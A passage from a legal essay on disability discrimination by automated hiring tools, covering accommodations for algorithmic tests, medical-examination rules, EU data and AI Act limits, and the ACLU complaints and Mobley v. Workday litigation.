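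These cases are awkward for an employer that lets software end contracts automatically. A warehouse system might, for example, dismiss anyone who picks fewer than 80 items an hour for four weeks. If a picker with a back injury manages 65, the employer must consider a lower target, lifting equipment or a vacant desk job before dismissing them. Maes (2026), in *Pauni recounts the counting of sick days*, reads the later ruling on sick leave in the same way, and argues that the duty to accommodate takes precedence over any general justification for dismissing people for absence. Since *Bervidi*, the employer may owe similar adjustments to a picker who cares for a disabled child.

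Article 5 also covers access to employment, although neither worker was applying for a job. Giving an applicant a different test is usually easier than finding an employee another post.

### What an accommodated score means

Employers buy assessment software partly because it scores every applicant on one scale. An accommodation can make an applicant's score harder to compare with the others, and how much harder depends on the accommodation.

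Extra time is the most familiar accommodation. If most people finish a reasoning test comfortably, giving someone with a hand impairment 50% more time barely changes what her score means. But if most people run out of time, extra minutes would raise almost anyone's score, so hers may overstate her reasoning ability. An employer that does not need speed could avoid this problem by relaxing the limit for everyone. In a game-based assessment, a longer countdown may not help, because the model may also score the delay before each click. The supplier would then have to change the scoring as well as the time limit.

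A test in another format, such as one that works with a screen reader, should produce comparable scores if the questions stay the same and the format does not change the skill being tested. Text questions about grammar convert well, but a question about a bar chart converts badly because a blind applicant has to remember twelve figures read aloud, while a sighted applicant can glance at them. The question then tests memory instead of reasoning. Supplying the figures in a table she can navigate would be closer to the original.

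If an applicant takes a different test altogether, the scores may not be comparable. A 70 on a spoken memory exercise is not the same as a 70 on a visual game, and the supplier may have too few results from the spoken version to work out percentiles. The employer can still set a standard for each test and let through everyone who meets it, but it will find it much harder to rank the applicant against people who took the other test.

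Captions and interpreters cause the fewest problems when they only help the applicant understand the questions. A deaf applicant who types her answers does the same task as everyone else, and her score needs no adjustment. Her score is less reliable if the software evaluates speech. Captions don't make speech recognition of her reply more accurate, and if an interpreter speaks for her, the software will measure the interpreter's tone and choice of words.

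The employer could also ignore one feature of the application. Kelly-Lyth mentions this possibility, and it suits the analyst's employment gap. Suppose the tool scores CVs by a weighted sum, and his closest rival has no gap:

| | Skills (50%) | Experience (30%) | Continuous employment (20%) | Full score | Score without continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst | 80 | 70 | 20 | 65.0 | 76.3 |
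| His rival | 75 | 70 | 100 | 78.5 | 73.1 |

The last column divides the remaining points by 0.8 so that it still runs from 0 to 100. If the employer drops continuity for the analyst alone, his 76.3 will still lose to her 78.5, although he has better skills and equal experience. To compare them fairly, the employer has to use the last column for both. This is easy with a weighted sum, but a machine-learning model may have detected the gap from several fields, including the dates of each job, and may lower the score for a blank field. Deleting one input may therefore change his score less than the employer expects, or lower it further.

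Finally, a person can assess the applicant. This suits people whose disabilities no supplier planned for, and it needs no new software. But it produces no score, so the recruiter has to decide how to fit the applicant into a ranked list. Kelly-Lyth warns that opting out of an unsuitable assessment may not help if the alternative is worse in practice. The alternative could be worse because it is slower. If the software fills the shortlist on Monday and a manager doesn't interview the applicant until Friday, the applicant has little chance of the job despite the accommodation.

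Neither law requires applicants' test results to be perfectly comparable. An employer can object that a change would stop the test measuring something the job needs. For example, extra time would stop a typing test measuring whether an emergency call handler types quickly enough. The objection that the software cannot rank the applicant is much weaker.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

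A complaint that the ACLU and others filed on 19 March 2025 shows how several of these problems can arise in one job application. D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks with a deaf accent, had worked for five tax seasons at Intuit, the maker of TurboTax tax software. Her manager encouraged her to apply for a seasonal manager position. The following account comes from the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), and no court or agency has publicly tested it.

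In June 2024 Intuit invited D.K. to a recorded interview on a platform made by HireVue, a supplier of hiring assessments. She knew the platform did not subtitle all its audio, so she asked for live captions typed by a trained person. Intuit replied that she could turn on HireVue's subtitles when she started. She found no such option and relied on the automated captions in Google Chrome, which made more mistakes, particularly with complicated words. The assessment took about three hours and included around a dozen video questions, mostly about managing people.

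Intuit rejected her in August. In September she received feedback by email advising her to give more concise and direct answers and to "practice active listening".

Speech recognition software had already caused D.K. trouble in her first year at Intuit. It measured how closely staff followed their phone scripts, and it misheard her accent and marked her down for straying. The ACLU alleges that her supervisors told her nothing could be done about the measure and moved her from phone calls to text chat. Intuit could have accommodated her by ignoring that measure, since customers rated her well. She had also warned the chair of Intuit's accessibility team about HireVue in 2023, so the company would find it hard to say it did not know of the problem.

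Both companies told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit". HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". An Intuit spokesperson said, "We provide reasonable accommodations to all candidates."

Friedman's answer matters a great deal to one half of the case, the ACLU's argument that HireVue's software probably transcribed D.K.'s speech badly and then scored the faulty transcript. The ACLU cites a study in which several speech recognition systems got half the words wrong on average for deaf and hard of hearing speakers. But its evidence that software scored D.K. is thin, because she inferred this from the return address and generic wording of the feedback email. If people watched and rated her answers, most of this argument fails.

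The claim about captions does not depend on AI. An employer may choose between accommodations that work, so Intuit's reply could have been good enough if accurate subtitles had existed. Whether they did is a question of fact, and the ACLU's own account leaves some doubt. The ACLU alleges at one point that there was no option to turn on subtitles, and at another that only portions of the audio lacked them.

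D.K. filed complaints with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *AI screening systems face fresh scrutiny*, an investigation and an attempt at settlement could follow, and D.K. would have 90 days to sue after receiving a right-to-sue letter. Public Justice, one of the organisations representing her, lists no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, and no finding, lawsuit or settlement had become public by early December 2026. The case may have progressed without public notice, because the law forbids the EEOC to publish charges.

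### Applicants who do not know what to ask for

D.K. was unusually well placed to request an accommodation because she had used Intuit's accommodation process as an employee and already knew the platform's faults. Even so, she was afraid to ask to skip the interview in case that hurt her chances. The invitation would have been little help to an applicant without her experience. According to the ACLU, it described a possible mix of video, essay and multiple-choice questions, with time limits to test the "ability to find the correct answer under a time constraint". It gave an address for technical support but did not mention accommodations.

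Requests for accommodation are important under both laws. Under the ADA, the employer's duty begins once it knows about a particular person's disability, and Kelly-Lyth reports that this is also the accepted view in EU law. Applicants can usually anticipate a problem with a human interviewer, as when someone who stammers knows that a telephone interview will be difficult. But a man with a tremor who is invited to play "a fun ten-minute challenge" cannot tell that the model times his clicks. The analyst has even less chance to react when software ranks his CV, because nobody asks him to do anything.

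An employer can reduce the problem by explaining the test. The EEOC's withdrawn guide recommended telling applicants in plain language which traits a tool assesses, how it assesses them and what might affect the rating. New York City requires employers to notify candidates before using automated tools to hire or promote, HR Dive reports. Such notice is useful only if it is specific, and a statement like "We use AI in recruitment" would not have helped the man with the tremor.

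In *Pauni*, Advocate General Rantos suggested to the CJEU that national courts could sometimes require an employer to check whether someone's absences were due to disability before dismissing them. Maes points out that the CJEU avoided the issue. In hiring, asking directly about disability would create its own difficulties, particularly in the United States. An employer can more safely tell every applicant what the assessment involves, then ask whether they need any changes to it.

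### Adjustments in advance and on request

Kelly-Lyth proposes that employers and suppliers build accessibility into the system from the start, with options such as longer time limits and screen-reader versions. They would then adapt the process further for individuals, if necessary by using a different tool.

She thinks neither features built in advance nor individual adjustments are enough alone. Built-in features cannot cover every disability or every way an employer might use the tool, for the reasons the EEOC gave in 2022. But individual adjustments often depend on earlier design choices. For example, a recruiter can turn on a screen-reader mode only if the software has one.

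The main legal objection is that Article 5 does not clearly require employers to prepare for applicants who have not yet appeared. Gerard Quinn argued as UN special rapporteur that the duty "may have an anticipatory dimension", giving foreseeable problems with screening and interview tools as an example, but this is not established in EU law. Kelly-Lyth instead relies on the ban on indirect discrimination. If a tool without accessibility features puts disabled people at a disadvantage, and an equally effective accessible tool is reasonably available, the employer will struggle to justify its choice. This seems right, and it gives employers a reason to ask about accessibility before signing a contract. The argument helps less when every supplier's product has the same fault.

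She also concedes that people have to disclose a disability to get an individual adjustment, that it is often hard to judge what is proportionate, and that the alternative process may be inferior. She replies that none of these problems began with algorithms. That is true of disclosure, but she understates how much harder software makes it for people to know that they should disclose anything.

An adjustment made for everyone can also disadvantage some disabled applicants. Replacing spoken questions with text helps deaf applicants but may hinder dyslexic ones. Letting each applicant choose either format without giving a reason would solve this and spare many people from disclosing a disability. Letting everyone choose extra time works less well in a test where speed raises scores, because nearly everyone would take it and disabled applicants would again be at a disadvantage.

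### A blind applicant and a timed visual game

A blind woman applies to an insurance company to advise customers by phone. She has done similar work for six years with a screen reader. The company sends her a link to a twelve-minute game in which shapes flash on a grid and the player clicks the ones that match. The supplier says the game measures working memory. Her screen reader cannot read anything on the page, so she emails the recruiter, explains the problem and asks for another way to be assessed.

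In the United States, the company now knows about her limitation, so section 12112(b)(5) applies. It offers her double time, but this is not an effective accommodation because she still could not see the shapes after 24 minutes. The discussion therefore has to continue, and she suggests a spoken memory exercise or an interview with a manager. If the supplier wants $40,000 to build an accessible version of the game, the company may be able to refuse that as an undue hardship, but it could hardly refuse a one-hour interview on the same ground. Paragraph (7), on impaired senses, also makes it hard for the company to insist on the game as a measure of memory. Its position would be different if the job itself required good eyesight, such as inspecting car paint for scratches.

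In the EU she would rely on Article 5, and the two cases from 2021 would support her claim. In *Tartu Vangla*, an Estonian prison dismissed an officer because his hearing fell below a legal minimum. Officers could wear glasses or contact lenses for the sight test but could not wear a hearing aid for the hearing test. The CJEU held that the rules went too far because they did not let the prison check whether he could do the job with a hearing aid or other accommodation. A memory test that works with glasses but not with a screen reader is open to much the same criticism.

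The other case concerned a blind juror in Bulgaria whom a judge had kept out of criminal trials. According to eucrim's *CJEU*, the court observed that the exclusion applied whatever the subject of the trial and that nobody had tried to find out whether accommodation was possible. She sat in many criminal cases after the courts began to allocate jurors electronically. The insurance company would make a similar mistake if it let the game reject every blind applicant for every post without looking at what each could do. The company could argue that an interview would be a disproportionate burden, but it would need evidence, and a national court would consider the company's size and any public money available.

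Suppose instead that she never sends the email, clicks at random, scores 4 out of 100 and receives an automatic rejection. Like the woman who told nobody about her Parkinson's disease, she has a weak accommodation claim but can still challenge the game for its effects. If she then writes to explain and asks for another assessment while the job is still open, the company knows that she is blind and would be unwise to refuse because the software has already decided.

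If the company agrees to an interview, it still has to decide how to handle her missing game score. Entering a zero would undo the accommodation, and entering the average would be a guess about her memory. The company would do better to leave the game out of her assessment and, before the shortlist closes, have a manager judge her on her interview and six years of experience.

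## Hiring tests that reveal a medical condition

An applicant who asks for a different test chooses to tell the employer about her disability. Many applicants would rather keep theirs private, and section 12112(d) of the U.S. Code protects them by restricting when an employer may seek medical information. An applicant can prove a breach without showing that a test lowered her score or that disabled people did worse on it than others.

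### Before an offer, after an offer and at work

Job application forms once asked about illnesses alongside work history, so a rejected applicant could not tell whether her health or her work history had counted against her. According to the EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance* (1995), Congress responded by requiring employers to evaluate an applicant's non-medical qualifications before they learn anything about her health.

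An employer may not require a medical examination, or ask whether an applicant has a disability or how severe it is, until it has made a conditional job offer. It may ask whether the applicant can do the job. The EEOC treats a question as disability-related if it is likely to elicit information about a disability, but not if it has many possible answers and only some would reveal such information. An employer may therefore ask how many days an applicant missed last year, but not how many days she was sick. It would break the rule if it used a tool to predict absence that asked applicants for their sick days. The EEOC also says an employer may not ask third parties, such as a former employer, for information it could not request from the applicant. An employer also may not collect medical answers before an offer, even if it promises not to read them until afterward.

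After a conditional offer, the employer may require a medical examination, even one unrelated to the job, if everyone entering the same job category takes it. The employer must keep the results confidential and in separate files. If the results lead it to reject someone because of a disability, it must justify the rejection. The offer must also be real, meaning the employer has already evaluated all the non-medical information it could reasonably obtain. A platform that combines a CV score, a game and a health questionnaire into one ranking could not meet this condition, because the employer would not have judged the non-medical part separately.

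Outside voluntary health programmes, an employer may require current employees to take medical examinations or ask them about disabilities only if this is job-related and consistent with business necessity. EEOC guidance generally expects the employer to have a reasonable belief, based on objective evidence, that a medical condition is impairing the employee's work or making them dangerous. A warehouse that made every picker wear a heart-rate monitor would struggle to meet that standard. The EEOC published a fact sheet on wearable technology in December 2024 but later withdrew it, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

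People without disabilities can also use the rule, as the Tenth Circuit accepted in *Griffin v. Steeltek* (1998) and the Eleventh Circuit in *Harrison v. Benchmark Electronics* (2010). However, proving a breach is easier than winning damages for it. In *Armstrong v. Turner Industries* (1998), the Fifth Circuit refused damages to an applicant who could show that the employer had asked an unlawful question but not that the question had harmed him.

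### When a test is medical

The EEOC defines a medical examination as a procedure or test that seeks information about someone's physical or mental impairments or health. Its 1995 guidance lists eight factors:

1. whether a health care professional, or someone trained by one, gives the test
2. whether such a person interprets the results
3. whether the test's design is meant to reveal an impairment or the state of someone's health
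4. whether the employer is trying to find out about the applicant's health
5. whether the test is invasive, for example by taking blood
6. whether it measures how well the applicant performs a task or how their body responds to it
7. whether people normally take it in a medical setting
8. whether it uses medical equipment

One factor can be enough to make a hiring test a medical examination. An employer that asks applicants to carry a thirty-pound box for twenty feet is testing whether they can do a task, but if it then takes their blood pressure, it has conducted a medical examination.

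The EEOC considers a psychological test medical if it provides evidence that would lead to identifying a mental disorder, but not if the employer uses it only to measure things such as honesty, tastes and habits.

In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center, Inc* (2005), the Seventh Circuit considered a personality test that psychologists also use to help diagnose mental illness. Steven, Michael and Christopher Karraker worked for a chain that rents out furniture and appliances. *ADA and Medical Examinations* (2006) describes the nine tests that the company required of anyone seeking promotion, which included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). All three brothers failed. Although they already worked for the company, both sides agreed to treat the tests as pre-employment because the brothers were seeking new positions.

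Several of the EEOC's factors favoured Rent-A-Center. The test involved no blood samples or medical equipment, and no psychologist interpreted the answers. The company said it scored them for traits relevant to work, and the trial judge agreed that it used the MMPI "solely for the purposes of discerning personality traits", as Workforce reported. The Seventh Circuit disagreed, relying mainly on the test's design. PLANSPONSOR quotes the court's explanation that the MMPI places people on scales for traits such as depression, paranoia and mania, and that high scores on some scales can contribute to a diagnosis. An employee with a paranoid disorder would probably score high for paranoia and lose the promotion, even if the company meant to measure something else.

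The brothers' victory was limited. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of their claims over the lost promotions. In August 2005 the trial court ordered the company to remove all the test results from its premises and stop considering them.

MTTLR's *The ADA and Personality Testing* (2008) describes a split between the Seventh and Eighth Circuits over the MMPI. In *Miller v. City of Springfield* (1998), the Eighth Circuit accepted its use on police recruits because psychological screening was job-related for that work. The article supports the Seventh Circuit's decision in *Karraker*, which also fits the statute better. Section 12112(d) lets employers justify medical examinations of existing employees as job-related, but it doesn't provide that defence for examinations before a job offer.

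### Emotify and the Aon assessments

On 6 October 2026, the ACLU complained to California's Civil Rights Department about Emotify, the test in which candidates match facial expressions to emotions. The complaint asks the department to go further than *Karraker*, in which Rent-A-Center had used a clinical questionnaire. Emotify is Criteria Corporation's own test and allegedly resembles clinical ones. The ACLU argues that it is likely to reveal information about a disability, so using it before a job offer could violate both the ADA and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. ACLU lawyer Olga Akselrod called using such a test early in hiring "patently unlawful". The announcement of the complaint includes no response from Criteria.

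"Patently" seems too strong. Emotify is supposed to measure emotional intelligence, and it scores performance on a task. Someone may misread faces because they are tired or have trouble recognising faces for reasons unrelated to autism. But a high MMPI score doesn't prove that someone is mentally ill either, and Rent-A-Center still lost. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of autistic and non-autistic people's scores. If Emotify separated the two groups about as well as a clinical test does, Criteria would find it hard to deny that employers were receiving the results of a rough autism screen.

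The ACLU had made similar allegations about Aon, a large consulting firm that sells hiring assessments. The ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Aon for unfair and deceptive practices. Aon had advertised its assessments as "bias-free", and test-takers were told in a guide that there was "no possibility of bias". The guide mentioned that online tests could be difficult for people with disabilities, but it discussed only physical disabilities, such as impaired sight. An autistic applicant who read it would have had little reason to ask for a different test.

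The complaint focuses on ADEPT-15, a personality test that presents statements in pairs. Applicants must choose the statement they agree with more, and an algorithm uses their answers to select the next pair from over 1,000 statements. The test scores applicants on fifteen traits, including "liveliness", "flexibility" and "positivity".

The ACLU compared the few statements it could find with two questionnaires that clinicians use to screen for autism. The ADEPT-15 statement "I do better when things are consistent and predictable" is similar to "I prefer to do things the same way over and over again" on the Autism Spectrum Quotient. Another Aon statement, about having difficulty telling how people feel from their faces, describes a skill similar to the one that the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test measures by having people judge emotions from photographs of eyes. Emotify's task sounds closer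 to that test, because candidates have to interpret faces and not just describe how well they do it.

Aon could reply that plenty of people who aren't autistic like predictability, so the question has many possible answers. The EEOC's withdrawn 2022 guide supports this reply. It said that a personality test does not make a disability-related inquiry by asking whether friends would describe an applicant as "generally optimistic", even though the answer might be related to some mental health diagnoses. But this reasoning works better for one statement than for a whole test. The Autism Spectrum Quotient has 50 statements, most of which would reveal little on their own. A court would need to know whether ADEPT-15's scores reveal more than the individual answers do.

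An Aon spokesperson told Legal Dive that the assessments follow industry best practices and EEOC, legal and professional guidelines, and that clients use the assessments alongside other checks. The statement included no response to the comparison with autism questionnaires.

The ACLU also filed EEOC charges against Aon and an employer that used its tests, on behalf of a biracial autistic applicant with mental health disabilities. He had never disclosed his autism, according to Tech Policy Press' *When Algorithms Learn to Discriminate*. No outcome from the FTC or the EEOC had become public by early December 2026. The EEOC's order to close disparate impact charges by 30 September 2025 may have ended part of his case. But Seyfarth says the closures applied to charges that alleged only disparate impact, and a claim that an employer conducted a medical examination does not depend on that theory.

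### When the software infers the condition

Suppose a company interviews applicants for a call centre by phone and asks only how they would handle a customer who wants a refund. Software scores each recording for "energy" by measuring pitch, pauses and speed. Depression can affect all three, so the software may pick up signs of an illness even though the employer asked nothing medical. American courts have not settled whether this is a medical inquiry.

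The applicant's best argument is that an employer can conduct a medical examination without asking a question, as it does when it takes an applicant's blood pressure. The EEOC wrote in 2022 that an employer would break the rule if, before making an offer, it used a tool that "could be used to identify an applicant's medical conditions." That would cover the voice software if it could detect depression, whatever the employer wanted to know. The purpose of the rule also supports her. Congress wanted employers to judge applicants' other qualifications before considering a hidden disability, and a score that drops because of depression mixes the two just as the old application forms did.

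The employer would answer that section 12112(d) forbids it to "conduct" an examination or "make inquiries", and that both involve trying to find something out. Interviewers also hear flat voices and see trembling hands, and nobody calls an interview a medical examination. If every tool that could reveal a condition broke the rule, a plain video call would too, because somebody could run the recording through diagnostic software. The EEOC's treatment of lie detectors also helps the employer. In 1995 the agency said that lie detectors were not medical examinations, even though they measure bodily responses, because they assess whether someone believes what they are saying, not the person's health.

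The lie detector example suggests deciding these cases by asking what the supplier built the tool to find out. Software that reports a "risk of depression" conducts a medical examination even if its evidence is a conversation about refunds. A typing test that counts errors is not a medical examination, although a tremor will cause some errors. The "energy" score is harder to classify. If the supplier trained its model on recordings of patients with depression and then renamed the result, the applicant could compare it to the MMPI, which remained a clinical test when Rent-A-Center scored it for other traits. If the supplier trained the model on sales figures, that comparison is much weaker, and she would do better to claim that the test screens her out.

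Massachusetts law raises a similar question about honesty, because it bans employers from making applicants take lie detector tests. Law and the Workplace's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025) describes *Baker v. CVS Health Corp.*, in which an applicant alleged that the company broke this law by using a video interview that scored "reliability, honesty, and integrity". In 2024 a federal court allowed the case to proceed, without finding that the software was a lie detector.

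The rule could especially help the healthy man whose mouse movements resemble those of someone with early Parkinson's disease. He probably meets none of the ADA's definitions of disability, but he doesn't have to if the game is a medical examination. He would need to find out how the supplier designed the game, and before he could expect damages, he would also need to show that it was the reason he didn't get the job.

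### Health data under EU law

The Directive has no equivalent of section 12112(d), but EU law restricts some of the same practices by protecting privacy. In *X v Commission* (1994), a man who had applied to work as a typist for the European Commission refused an HIV test. The Commission's doctor instead ordered a blood count that could indicate AIDS, and the Commission rejected the applicant as unfit. The Court of Justice held that his refusal ruled out any test "liable to point to" the illness. The court thus treated testing for signs of a condition much like testing for the condition itself. However, the case involved an EU institution and an explicit refusal, so it would not automatically cover a private employer's software.

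The main protection is Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which forbids organisations from processing health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that an employer needs to meet its duties under employment law, such as a request for an interpreter. Another covers assessments of working capacity by professionals bound by secrecy. Explicit consent can also be enough, but only if applicants give it freely, which is doubtful when they could be rejected for refusing.

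The CJEU counts some data as sensitive because of what can be inferred from it. In *OT* (2022), a Lithuanian law required some officials' declarations of interests, including their partners' names, to be published online. The court held that Article 9 of the GDPR applied because readers could deduce the officials' sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it added that Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct or the organisation was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even when no prescription is needed and the customer may be buying for someone else.

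These rulings partly settle the question that remains open in American law. If software labels the healthy man "possible Parkinson's", the label is very likely health data, even though it is wrong and nobody asked for it. It is less clear whether the call centre's "energy" score is health data. The applicant would argue that her recording reveals depression to anyone with the right model. The employer would argue that this would make every voice recording health data, and that in the decided cases ordinary people could make the deduction without a model. The CJEU has not said how difficult an inference can be before Article 9 stops applying.

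As in the Fifth Circuit, a breach alone does not entitle a claimant to compensation. The CJEU held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a person claiming under the GDPR must show actual damage, though it need not be serious. Data protection authorities can fine the employer without proof of damage.

### The EU ban on emotion recognition at work

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Like the American rule on medical examinations, the ban applies whether or not the tool treats disabled people worse.

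The European Commission's non-binding guidelines apply the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work to recruitment. They limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice or the way someone types, so it does not cover software that looks for anger in the words of a written answer. The Act's preamble lists sadness, embarrassment and satisfaction as examples of emotions, but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A haulage company can therefore use a camera to detect whether a driver is falling asleep. Under the guidelines' narrow reading of the medical exception, employers cannot use it to detect burnout or depression among staff.

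In *Screened Out Onscreen* (2021), Moss imagines a video interview in which software measures tiny facial movements and marks down an applicant who finds eye contact unnatural, partly because she seems nervous. This interview would now be illegal in the EU. Because nervousness is an emotion, the employer could not use the score even if nervous people did perform worse.

The ban would not stop either product in the ACLU's main allegations. In Emotify, candidates interpret other people's faces, but the software does not interpret theirs. In ADEPT-15, they choose between written statements. An autistic applicant in the EU would have to challenge either product under Article 9 of the GDPR or as indirect discrimination.

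Suppliers may also try to avoid the ban by reporting personality instead of emotion. Software that lowers the accounts analyst's score for "confidence" because it infers that he looks anxious has still inferred an emotion. The ban is much harder to apply if the software rates his "hireability" directly from his facial movements, even though the stroke may affect that score just as much.

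## The Workday lawsuit and who is liable, employer or software supplier

Most employers buy their hiring software, so responsibility for a rejection may lie with both the supplier that built the scoring model and the employer that chose to use it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California is considering whether the supplier can be liable as well as the employer. The case matters partly because of Workday's size. Two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are Workday customers, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*.

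### Whom the ADA binds

Title I of the ADA forbids discrimination by a "covered entity", which section 12111 of the U.S. Code defines as an employer, an employment agency, a union or a joint committee of unions and management. A software supplier employs its own staff, but its software scores people who have applied to work for someone else. To sue the supplier under Title I, those applicants have to show that it fits one of the categories. The most useful is "employer", because the definition includes "any agent" of a business with 15 or more employees.

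The employer's liability is clearer than the supplier's. Section 12112(b)(2) forbids an employer to take part in a "contractual or other arrangement" that subjects its applicants or employees to discrimination. According to the EEOC's interpretive guidance, this applies whether or not the employer intended that effect. An employer therefore cannot defend itself against a blind applicant's claim by saying that another company designed the test. A contractual promise from the supplier that its tool was lawful is no defence against the applicant either, though it may allow the employer to recover its losses from the supplier.

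Paragraph (2) doesn't make the supplier liable, because it binds only covered entities.

### Mobley's first two complaints

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. Many of the applications included a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and he alleges that people with depression and anxiety are likely to do worse on these.

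Mobley did not sue any of the employers, so his case depends on Workday being liable. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his complaint but allowed him to amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. He had argued that Workday was an employment agency, an agent of the employers or an "indirect employer" (a company that interferes with someone's relationship with their actual employer). The judge found that the facts he alleged did not support any of these theories, and that he had not adequately identified the practice that caused the harm.

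The judge ruled on Mobley's amended complaint on 12 July 2024 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). This time she rejected for good the theory that Workday was an employment agency. Under the ADA, an employment agency regularly undertakes to "procure employees for an employer", and she read "procure" as finding candidates. Mobley had found the vacancies himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and encountered Workday's software only when he clicked to apply.

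But she accepted the agent theory, holding that an agent can be liable as an employer if the employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had alleged enough to suggest that Workday's customers had done this. Workday advertised on its website "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", and Mobley had received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

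Workday could not escape liability merely because its software rejected the applicants. Judge Lin cited *Spirt* (1982), in which the Second Circuit held a pension administrator liable as an agent for using mortality tables that gave men higher retirement benefits. She wrote that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

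She also gave an example of suppliers that are not agents. Suppose an employer sorts its workers by date of birth in a spreadsheet, rejects everyone over forty and notifies them by email. The makers of the spreadsheet and email programs would not be liable, because their products play no part in deciding whom to reject. A CV database that recruiters search by keyword is probably close to the spreadsheet, while a model that determines which features of a CV matter is much closer to the system Mobley described.

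Mobley's claim of disparate impact on disabled applicants also survived. Judge Lin applied the same test to race, age and disability. It requires a significant effect on a protected group, a specific practice and a causal link between them. She did not discuss whether the ADA's ban on screening out "an individual" would let Mobley win without evidence about a group. She compared his rejections to one employer turning down 100 similar, qualified applicants. The rejections were enough for a complaint, but they are weak evidence about disability in particular. His race, his age or something in his CV that put off employers whether or not they used the software could explain them equally well.

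Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, which concerned only race and age, failed because awareness of a tool's effects does not prove that Workday intended them. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that the EEOC had supported Mobley against Workday's motion, citing guidance that it later deleted.

### The collective action of 2025 covers only age

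In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants and invite them to join his age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) relies on a procedure from the Fair Labor Standards Act, a federal wage law. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act incorporates that procedure but the ADA does not, so applicants cannot use it for disability claims.

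Some of Judge Lin's reasoning could still help disabled claimants. Workday said it does not recommend candidates or screen them out. Judge Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She reasoned that software can take part in a hiring decision without rejecting anyone automatically. The weight each employer gave the results did not matter at that stage, because the applicants were allegedly competing "on unequal footing" either way. On this reasoning, a supplier could not end a case early just by saying that a recruiter always makes the final decision.

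### What the June 2026 ruling decided

Three more plaintiffs later joined the lawsuit. One of them, Jill Hughes, is a cancer survivor with asthma. On 6 March 2026 Judge Lin dismissed her ADA claim because the complaint made "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products discriminated against people with physical disabilities, according to HR Dive (2026). The complaint had described tests that might reveal anxiety or depression, but this did not help Hughes. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing doubted that a screening tool would reveal cancer or asthma, though she expected similar arguments to succeed on other facts.

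Three weeks later, the plaintiffs amended the complaint to allege that Workday's tools use interruptions in employment, medical leave and "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery", which are all proxies for illness. The allegation is more plausible for cancer than for asthma, which many people manage without taking months off work.

On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin refused to dismiss Hughes's amended claim about "proxy indicators" of disability, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported. She decided only a procedural question and did not approve the theory itself. In March she had given Hughes permission to fix her claim. Workday argued that the permission did not extend to a new theory about proxies for physical disability, and Judge Lin held that it did.

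*The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, points out that Workday did not argue that the allegations were insufficient. Judge Lin therefore did not hold that screening by proxy violates the ADA, or that it would if everything Hughes alleged were true. Workday can still dispute both points.

The rest of the order confirms that permission was the issue. The judge threw out two additions because she had not authorised them, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. One was a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants. The other was a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same tools to hire its own staff.

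### Direct liability under California law

The June order went further on California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that it could be liable as an agent under that law only if its customers were liable too. Judge Lin disagreed, relying on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), a California Supreme Court case about a company that medically screened job applicants for employers. The court held that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for what it does on the employer's behalf. An applicant relying on *Raines* therefore doesn't first have to prove a case against each employer that rejected her.

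Judge Lin also held that people who live and apply for jobs outside California can sue under the state's law, because the complaint alleges that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. A week earlier, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she had called Workday's position "odd" because it would apparently expose the company to "the laws of all 50 states".

The plaintiffs' California claims are about race, sex and age, but the Act also bans disability discrimination. A disabled applicant in Ohio could therefore try the same argument against a Californian supplier, though it would not help her against one that built and ran its software in Texas.

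### The dispute since July 2026

Workday told Reuters in June that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". This does not answer Hughes's complaint that a tool can penalise the effects of an illness without identifying the illness. Workday also says that its tools do not make hiring decisions. This denial matters more because the agent theory depends on what customers delegated to Workday.

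In July Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling on the age claims. On 14 September the plaintiffs asked her to certify the case as a class action, which would let them represent other applicants without each one having to join. The proposed classes cover disability as well as race, sex and age.

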